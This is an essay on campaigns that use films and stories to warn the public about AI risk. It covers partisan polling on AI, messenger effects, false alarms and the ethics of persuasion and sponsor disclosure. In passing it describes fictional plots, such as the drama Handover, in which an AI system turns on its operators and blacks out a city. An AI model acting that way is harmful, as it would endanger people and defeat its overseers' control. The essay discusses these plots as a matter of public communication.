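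Climate change is the example that most worries people who want AI to stay out of party politics. In the late 1990s, roughly half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats and two-fifths of Republicans said so. *An Inconvenient Truth*, which starred a former Democratic candidate for president, came out between those polls, so it is an obvious possible cause of the split.

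The film itself cannot have done much of this, because few Americans saw it in cinemas, and the studies by Nolan and Jacobsen suggest that it made its audience more concerned. The gap also already existed. In July 2006, the Pew Research Center published a poll on global warming, conducted the previous month, subtitled "Partisanship Drives Opinion".

Al Gore himself may have mattered more than his film, because many people who never saw it saw him on the news. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of climate coverage and found that Republican voters grew more sceptical in response to messages from prominent Democrats. If they are right, a film presented by a politician can contribute to polarisation even if it changes no viewer's mind.

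Party leaders can divide the public without a film. In autumn 1997, President Clinton campaigned for the Kyoto climate treaty and critics campaigned against it. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after, and found that strong Democrats and strong Republicans had moved apart, nearly nine years before *An Inconvenient Truth* was released. In 2008 the Republican nominee, John McCain, still supported a limit on carbon emissions, but within two years most of his party's leaders opposed one.

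Only an experiment can cleanly separate the effect of the messenger from the effect of the message. Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs (2018) corrected false claims about climate change and varied who delivered the corrections. Corrections from Republicans worked best, probably because Republicans seemed to be speaking against their own side's interests. The equivalent for AI might be a venture capitalist or a senator close to the industry who asks for safety tests.

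### The party gap on AI

Republicans were at first more worried about AI than Democrats. Tech Brew (2025) reported that in Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI. By June 2025 the two parties were equally concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*.

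Polls from 2026 show more concern about AI or more support for regulating it among Democrats than among Republicans. In June the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, asked about formal government review of the most advanced models before release. Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* gives the results. In September YouGov asked how serious AI's risks are. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the October figures.

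| Date | View | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | Not listed separately | 50% |
| June 2026 | Support a formal review before release | 76% | 63% | 64% |
| September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 45% | 29% |
| October 2026 | Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 56% | 61% |

The questions differ, so the table does not show a trend. It does suggest that the parties disagree more about how serious the danger is than about what the government should do, since a majority of Republicans supported both kinds of regulation. YouGov's repeated question about AI ending humanity is a better guide to the trend. Since 2023, liberals have become much more concerned about this and conservatives' views have barely changed, so opinion has polarised without a backlash.

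Some goals still have broad public support. About eight in ten adults want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Associated Press, 2026) describes worries about AI as crossing party lines.

Political changes in Washington explain the new partisan gap at least as well as stories do. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. In between, Donald Trump returned to the White House and embraced the AI industry. Anthropic, which quarrelled with his administration over military uses of its models, had a gap of only one point. Trust in regulators may also have shifted with the change of president. Pew Research Center's *In a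 shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats now had less faith than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI.

Naming politicians makes the partisan divide look much larger. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes. The 65-point gap was the smallest of any issue in the survey. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. A campaign that presents AI safety as a reason to oppose a president would probably divide its audience by party in a similar way.

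Neither party has a consistent lead with voters on AI yet. In September 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a *New York Times*/Siena poll that gave Republicans a small lead on which party voters trust to handle AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant lead for Democrats.

Politicians may divide before the public does. *How new issues become polarized* found that legislators in both parties broadly supported AI policy in the early years, when coalitions had not settled and there were few signals about what a loyal Democrat or Republican should think. It identifies possible triggers for division, such as rival definitions of the problem and arguments over policy tools. But *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that Republican local officials were already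 less supportive of regulation than Democratic officials in 2022 and 2023, when Republican voters were more worried about AI than Democratic voters.

Storytelling about AI risk won't necessarily divide people by party. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, in December 2025. Support for regulation varied with how risky people thought AI was, but not clearly with whether they placed themselves on the left or the right. However, an average over seven countries could hide a gap in one of them. In Germany, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) found that support for legal requirements depended partly on which parties people intended to vote for.

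### Messengers and rival campaigns

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people receive the same warning about AI from a Democrat or a Republican. The closest is a registered trial, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, that was due to run from August to November 2026. Some participants are asked to think about their economic identity before they divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different effects of AI. This could show whether how people think of themselves changes which harms they care about, but not whether a Republican messenger would reassure Republicans. To test that, a campaign could have a senator from each party record the same introduction to *Handover* and show each version to a random half of the audience.

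Messengers can put people off for reasons other than party. The conservatives in Engagious' dial tests, for example, did not trust warnings from the heads of AI companies.

Most experiments on AI also leave out opposing campaigns. Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in 2007 that when people hear opposing arguments about a policy, the effects tend to cancel out unless one argument is clearly stronger. Experiments without opposing messages therefore probably overestimate the effect a film would have if the industry advertised against it.

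Opponents can counter a story about AI risk without denying the danger. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet they were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead. An advertisement that says China will build the system anyway could leave viewers afraid and still cancel a film's effect on policy. No experiment has yet tested a story about AI takeover against such an advertisement.

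### Does science fiction make warnings easier to dismiss?

Trippenbach and colleagues think science fiction both helps and hurts. Films such as *The Matrix* and *Ex Machina* give people a way to picture losing control of AI, but they may also make an AI takeover seem as fictional as a superhero villain. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*. The scholars agreed that extreme stories about AI, whether hopeful or frightening, were unhelpful, and many thought they distracted the public from what the technology can really do. These opinions are informed, but the study didn't include audiences, so it can't establish how the stories affected them.

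The little evidence from audiences leans towards science fiction being harmless or helpful. Reminders of films about killer robots did not weaken opposition to autonomous weapons in Carpenter and Young's experiment, and the dial-test groups that brought up *The Terminator* still came to find future dangers plausible. Neither study was designed to test whether science fiction leads people to dismiss AI risk. Researchers could test this cheaply by showing people the same explainer with or without an opening clip from *The Terminator*.

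### When a prediction fails

If the superhuman AI that *AI 2027* describes doesn't exist by the start of 2028, critics will point that out, and people may take the next warning less seriously.

False alarms do seem to have this effect with tornadoes. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in American regions where a larger share of warnings had been false, presumably because residents had learned to ignore them. The effect may be weaker for AI forecasts. Those residents might hear several warnings a year and know within an hour whether each was right, but most people have never heard of *AI 2027*, and those who have may not remember its date.

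The risk may be greater among journalists and legislators who remember the prediction. Advocates can lower it by stating a probability and a range of dates, though a story needs its events to happen at a particular time. Researchers have a rare chance to study this because they know the deadline in advance. In 2027, they could ask people who have read the scenario how much they trust its authors and how worried they are about AI, then ask the same people again a year later.

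### Making AI look powerful

Among the general public, fear of AI's power seems to work against the industry, even though a story about a machine that outwits humanity also presents AI as an extraordinarily capable product. The mock article about AI's risks reduced support for developing AI further.

Warnings about AI may have drawn in some of the people who went on to build it, and a few investors or founders can matter more than millions of viewers. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because he feared what Google might do with advanced AI. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about superhuman AI, had done more than anyone to accelerate its development, in part by helping the AI company DeepMind get funding. Altman may have been teasing a critic, and DeepMind might have found the money elsewhere, but it is hard to dismiss the possibility that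 warnings had this effect.

Those warnings were mostly essays and conversations among enthusiasts when few others took advanced AI seriously. Investors today can look at AI companies' sales, so they are unlikely to learn much from a film. Stories may influence governments more. A leader who responds to a story about AI takeover by worrying about China, as Vice-President Vance did with *AI 2027*, has a reason to speed up AI development.

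## When is it ethical to persuade the public with stories?

A storytelling campaign could change people's minds without backfiring and still treat its audience badly. The most serious objection is that stories may persuade people by making them less critical. If so, a good thriller could convince its audience that AI will escape human control, or that AI is perfectly safe, regardless of which is true, and people's beliefs would depend on who had hired the better writers.

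### Learning false facts from fiction

Experiments support part of this objection. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) gave people short stories containing true and false claims about the real world. A character might call the Atlantic the world's largest ocean. On a later general knowledge test, people repeated both the true and the false claims. They knew they were using the stories, but reading a false claim also made them more likely to think they had already known it beforehand.

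Knowing the right answer gives people little protection against errors in a story. *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013) found that people picked up errors even on questions they had earlier answered correctly and with the highest confidence. Warnings don't seem to help much either. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), students who knew that the stories contained errors relied on the stories just as much as students who didn't. They picked up fewer errors only when they had to press a key each time they spotted one, and they still picked up some. An opening caption saying that parts of a film are speculative may therefore do little.

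But stories may be no worse than other texts at teaching people false facts. *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* found that people learned more false facts from a list of sentences than from a story, perhaps because readers of a story concentrate on how events fit together and forget the details. The false facts in these experiments were also mostly passing remarks. Viewers are more likely to question the main claim of a drama like *Handover*, that an AI system could turn on its operators, than a line about how power stations work. David Rapp and colleagues found in 2014 that readers relied less on false information from stories with unrealistic settings, such as fantasy and science fiction, so a drama set in an ordinary control room needs more careful fact-checking than one set on a spaceship.

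### Why tell stories at all?

One defence of persuading the public with stories is that no presentation of the facts is neutral. Brown and Singhal, in *Ethical Considerations of Promoting Prosocial Messages Through the Popular Media*, point out that if society got rid of every film and programme that influences people, there would be little left to watch. They consider persuasion a necessary part of a free society. A comedy about a lovable robot also has a message about AI, whether or not its writers intended one. So a story isn't wrong merely because it is selective, but some selections are fairer than others. A documentary that interviews ten experts who fear AI and none who don't is less fair than one that interviews five of each.

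A story can also make a real danger easier to understand. Dahlstrom and Ho (2012), in *Ethical Considerations of Using Narrative to Communicate Science*, give the example of rising seas. The worst effects are in the future, so a true story could only follow a scientist making predictions or somebody coping with today's smaller rise. A story about an invented character living with the sea at its predicted height might give people a more accurate idea of what is coming. The same argument applies less strongly to AI takeover. Scientists can predict sea levels much better than they can predict what future AI systems will do, so more of a story about takeover has to be guesswork.

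Finally, if advocates refuse to tell stories, the public will hear only the stories that others tell. Dahlstrom and Ho suggest that it may even be unethical for scientists to leave such a useful technique to people who know less. They cite the radio journalist Robert Krulwich, who told young scientists in 2008 to fight creationism with stories of their own. AI companies already tell stories, for example in Meta's advertisements about its data centre in Altoona. Advocates have good reason to respond to these stories, but that doesn't excuse misleading the public.

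### Purpose and accuracy

Dahlstrom and Ho ask three questions about any story meant to communicate science. Is its purpose to help people understand or to make them agree? How accurate does it need to be? Should the communicator use a story at all?

A story meant to help people understand an issue might follow several characters who disagree and make their values explicit, while one meant to win agreement might follow a single character who comes round to the favoured view. *Handover* is the second kind. Dahlstrom and Ho think it is easy to justify using stories to help people understand, but they accept that using them to win agreement can also be right, for example to promote vaccination.

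Whether it is ethical to persuade the public with stories may depend partly on the issue. The political scientist Roger Pielke distinguishes "tornado politics", where everyone wants to escape the tornado and scientific evidence can show them how, from "abortion politics", where people disagree about values and science can't settle the matter. Persuasion may be easier to justify in tornado politics.

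AI risk has features of both. Almost everyone wants to avoid extinction, but experts disagree about whether AI threatens to cause it. People who agree about the danger may also disagree about how much medical progress or economic growth to give up for safety. It is therefore easier to justify a film that persuades people to take the danger seriously than one that persuades them to support a particular law. Pielke also warns scientists not to claim that the evidence compels a policy, because this hides the values behind the policy. An expert in a film would be making such a claim by saying that science leaves no choice but to halt AI development.

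Accuracy is harder to judge in a story than in an article, because a story can be accurate in some ways and not in others. An invented plot can show real procedures, and a true story can be so unusual that it gives a false impression. Dahlstrom and Ho think writers can sometimes make one part of a story less accurate to make another part clearer. A children's story about making ethanol could describe yeast as waiting for the right temperature to eat its lunch, and still explain the process correctly. In a story about AI, a writer could reasonably invent the company and compress a year into a week. Inventing an ability that no expert expects AI to have would be harder to defend, because viewers are trying to learn what AI could do.

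Whether to use a story at all depends partly on who is speaking. People expect stories from journalists, but they might trust a scientist less for telling one. This possible loss of trust matters for AI because many of the people who warn about extinction, including Soares and Yudkowsky, rely on their reputations as researchers. Dahlstrom and Ho knew of no research on what the public expects of scientists.

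### Who decides what is good for the audience?

Producers of entertainment-education usually say they promote "prosocial" messages, which Brown and Singhal define as ones that most members of a society consider desirable. Brown and Singhal don't trust governments or commercial producers to decide alone which messages qualify, and want the public to debate it.

By their definition, a drama that promotes independent safety standards for AI would qualify in the United States, because most Americans want such standards, but one that promotes a complete halt probably wouldn't. Advocates of a halt have every right to make films that argue for it, but they should present them as advocacy for a contested position, not as public education.

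Brown and Singhal also ask whether it is fair to aim a message at one group and leave out others who might benefit. For example, researchers in Tanzania kept a radio serial about family planning and AIDS off the air in one region for two years to create a comparison group. Some people there might have avoided an unwanted pregnancy if they had heard it. A trial of an AI film would raise much less concern, because nobody's health is likely to depend on seeing the film two months earlier.

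A fourth question is whether it is ethical for countries to export their values through entertainment. Most films and videos about AI risk come from the United States and Britain. Filmmakers who urge Indian or Nigerian viewers to support a halt are asking them to give up benefits they may value more than the filmmakers do.

Their last question is whether producers should risk unintended effects. The Indian soap opera *Hum Log* featured a self-sacrificing mother, Bhagwanti, whose suffering was supposed to show why women needed equality. Brown and Singhal report that 80% of the women who watched it saw her as a positive role model. Viewers of *Handover* might similarly admire the company's boss for refusing to let fear stop progress. Producers can't foresee every such reaction, but they should at least hold a test screening to look for them.

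### Persuasion and manipulation

Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. According to one common view, persuasion gives people reasons they can assess for themselves, whereas manipulation bypasses or weakens their ability to assess them. This view explains what is wrong with subliminal advertising, but it seems too broad. Music, casting and camera angles influence viewers without giving them reasons, so almost every film would count as manipulative. Emotion also doesn't always impair judgement. For example, someone who feels no fear when she hears that her building is on fire probably hasn't understood the danger.

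In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle argued instead that someone manipulates others when she tries to give them beliefs, desires or emotions that she doesn't consider appropriate. Suppose the producer of *Handover* thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe. On Noggle's account, she can use frightening music without manipulating viewers, as long as she is trying to make them only as worried as she thinks a 10% chance deserves. She would be manipulating them if she tried to frighten them into donating more by convincing them that catastrophe is almost certain.

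Noggle's account fits most people's intuitions about such cases, but it makes whether a story is ethical depend entirely on the producer's sincerity. A sincere producer can still be careless or wrong, so audiences also need protection that doesn't depend on her motives, such as sources they can check.

People disagree about whether a manipulative story is always wrong. Dahlstrom and Ho contrast Kantian and utilitarian views. Immanuel Kant held that people must never treat others merely as a means to an end, so on his view manipulation is never acceptable. Utilitarians judge an action by whether it does more good than harm, so they could accept manipulation if the benefits were large enough.

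A utilitarian has good reason to follow a firm rule against deception, even when the danger is extinction and the benefits of lying could look enormous. An advocate who thinks a dishonest film would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million would expect it to save 8,000 of the world's eight billion people on average, which might seem to justify the lie. But someone who thinks AI will soon cure cancer could use the same reasoning to justify lying about its safety. The advocate may also be wrong about the danger, or about whether the film would reduce it. If the lie came out, people would have less reason to believe the next warning.

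### The White House's anti-drug scripts

An American government programme shows why the audience should know who is paying. In late 1997 Congress approved $1 billion over five years for anti-drug advertising, on condition that television networks gave the government a free advertisement for each one it bought. The networks disliked giving away so much time, so in 1998 the White House Office of National Drug Control Policy offered them an alternative, which the journalist Daniel Forbes described in *Prime-time propaganda* (Salon, 2000). A network that put an approved anti-drug message into a drama or comedy could take back some of the time it owed and sell it to other advertisers.

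The office counted an approved half-hour programme as three 30-second advertisements and an hour-long one as five. If an advertisement during an hour-long drama cost $100,000, an approved episode was worth $500,000 to the network. The hospital drama *ER* earned back $1.4 million of advertising time, apparently for several episodes. The official who ran the campaign estimated that the networks had gained nearly $25 million in total.

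Officials and contractors also read scripts in advance and asked for changes. The original script for one episode of the comedy *Smart Guy* had two cool, popular children drinking or taking drugs at a party. After a contractor objected, the writers made them losers who hid in a utility room. Forbes spoke to about 20 writers, producers and production executives, and found that at most one of them had known about the money. John Tinker, an executive producer of *Chicago Hope*, had made an anti-drug episode at the request of the company that part-owned the series. When he learned of the arrangement, he said it "smells manipulative".

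President Clinton denied that there was anything inappropriate about the drug-control office's deal with the television networks, according to Salon's *White House defends TV drug-ad deal* (2000). In a letter to Salon (2000), the office insisted that the programme had never been secret. The *Los Angeles Times* had covered the use of programme content on its front page in 1998, and Congress had authorised it. Forbes replied that even the chairmen of the two congressional subcommittees responsible had not known about the financial incentives for television. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, called the government's attempt to alter programmes unconstitutional, and Salon's *Propaganda for dollars* (2000) raised the question of whether the networks had broken the laws against undisclosed payments. Salon's *The quiet death of prime-time propaganda* (2001) reported that the office ended the scheme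 with a directive of 31 May 2001.

The office's defence does not address the main complaint. Despite the 1998 newspaper article, a teenager watching *Smart Guy* was not told that the government had influenced the scene. She would probably have taken it as the writers' idea of what such parties are like. Dahlstrom and Ho quote a principle the US broadcasting regulator stated in 1963, that "listeners are entitled to know by whom they are being persuaded". The principle applies even when the message seems harmless, as "don't take drugs" does to most people. If sponsors had to identify themselves only when a message was controversial, they would decide what counted as controversial.

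The designated-driver campaign is a less clear case. Viewers were not told during an episode of *Cheers* that Harvard had asked the writers to include the idea, but Harvard paid nothing, and the writers knew who was asking and could refuse freely. The same applies to programmes that give screenwriters free expert advice about AI. A reasonable rule would require funders to identify themselves to the audience if they pay for a story or can change it. This would cover both the YouTube videos that AI safety groups sponsor and the short films that Google commissioned.

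### Presenting a danger that experts disagree about

Stories are bad at presenting disagreement because their events usually settle it. An engineer in *Handover* might give excellent reasons for thinking the company can always shut the system down, but when the system then blacks out the city, the audience concludes that he was foolish. A writer can reduce this problem by adding a second ending, as *AI 2027* did, or by telling viewers afterwards that many experts think such events are unlikely.

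Some critics think the disagreement is a reason not to tell such stories. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk from AI. The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replied that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in every ten million flights, and he suggests this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the whole species. He accepts that major figures stand on both sides of the debate. But because everyone could die if a reassurance proved false, he thinks the people who want to set the danger aside have more to prove.

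Price's argument is a good defence of making a film about an unlikely catastrophe, but not of making that catastrophe look probable. He considers the objection that his principle would let people block almost anything by imagining a big enough disaster, and answers that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. His case therefore depends on those probabilities, and campaigners who rely on it should tell people what they are.

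But a story can leave out the probability without misleading people. Dahlstrom and Ho discuss a true story about someone who refuses a vaccine and then develops polio. They call it "representationally inaccurate" because most people who refuse the vaccine won't get polio. There are no comparable statistics for AI takeover, so nobody can say how unrepresentative a story about it is. But a producer can test what viewers conclude. If she thinks the risk is 10% and her test audience's average estimate after watching is 12%, leaving out the number has done no harm. If their average estimate is 60%, she has misled them, even if she can defend every line in the film.

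Putting the number on screen may not be enough to correct this. Dahlstrom and Ho cite research from 1994 in which vivid examples distorted people's sense of a risk even though they had also read that it was low. The producer would need to retest the film with the number included, and perhaps change the story.

### The dispute over *The AI Doc*

The linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of claims about AI's power, agreed to be interviewed for *The AI Doc* because she thought its director, Daniel Roher, wanted to help his audience make sense of the debate. Muldowney and Bender say he instead gave a platform to extreme predictions without checking them. They cite one speaker who said AI can generate images "from scratch" and another who said it can find the patterns of the entire universe. They also object to how the film is structured. Roher first meets people who fear AI, then people who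 are excited about it, and then seems to consult a new group to help him choose between them, but many of the clips in this third part come from interviews viewers have already seen.

The complaint about structure is serious. Documentary makers often rearrange footage, but viewers could mistake the people in the third part for independent judges. The complaint about fact-checking is partly right. Image generators do learn from huge collections of existing pictures, although the speaker may only have meant that users don't need to supply any. Muldowney and Bender are less convincing when they describe the more powerful AI that both camps expect as "imaginary". The Hugging Face incident later that year made some of the fears in the film look less far-fetched. Bender is also not a neutral reviewer, since she was interviewed for *Ghost in the Machine*, the rival documentary she recommends instead.

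Roher's defenders can say that the film is openly the story of one frightened father, so nobody should mistake it for a neutral survey. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology offers a different defence. He says companies and countries are in an arms race, which will change once they fear a loss for everybody more than losing to each other. If he is right, a frightening film could do a lot of good. But that doesn't answer Bender's complaint that the film left its audience badly informed.

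### Tests for a campaign

The scholars Chubb and colleagues interviewed thought stories about AI often served the interests of the people telling them. Chubb and colleagues recommend asking who is telling a story, in what genre and for what purpose. A campaign could turn these concerns into four tests to apply before releasing a film.

| Test | How to check it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
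| Does the audience know who paid? | Name the sponsor in the film or video itself | A network earns credit for a message without telling viewers |
| Can viewers check the factual claims? | Publish a source for each claim and list what the writers invented | An expert exaggerates what AI can do today and nobody corrects it |
| Do viewers understand the uncertainty? | Ask a test audience how likely the events are and whether experts agree | Most viewers leave thinking that takeover is certain |
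| Are viewers still persuaded once they know the aim? | Tell a random half of a test audience the aim beforehand | The film persuades only those who didn't know |

The last and most demanding test is whether a story still persuades people who know its aim. Dahlstrom and Ho report, citing a 2010 study, that stories become much less persuasive when people realise that somebody is trying to persuade them. They question whether it is ethical to use a technique that works only when the audience doesn't notice it. Suppose *Handover* raises support for safety tests from 50% to 59% among viewers who don't know its aim. If it raises support to 57% among viewers who do, the producer loses little by being open. If support among those viewers stays at 50%, the film works only on people who don't know its aim.

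A fall could also mean that viewers disliked the sponsor. A Republican might reject a sound argument on learning that a Democratic donor had paid for it. To check, the producer could tell a third group that the film is meant to persuade them, but not who funded it. If that group is persuaded and the group that knows the sponsor isn't, the problem is the sponsor's reputation. The campaign should still disclose the sponsor, but it might look for additional funders whom more of the audience trusts.

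Reasonable people could accept all four tests and still disagree about particular films. Some would object to any campaign that relies on fear, however accurate, while others would say that adults who choose to watch a thriller have agreed to be frightened. They might also disagree about which experts a film should include when it describes the range of opinion, since including or leaving out a few well-known pessimists could change that range a lot.

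The hardest disagreement is about fiction. George Orwell did not tell readers of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* how likely its events were, and few people think he should have. A funder who pays for a drama to change opinion before a vote seems to owe its audience more than a novelist does. Yet an independent writer could produce the same drama and leave viewers with the same beliefs.
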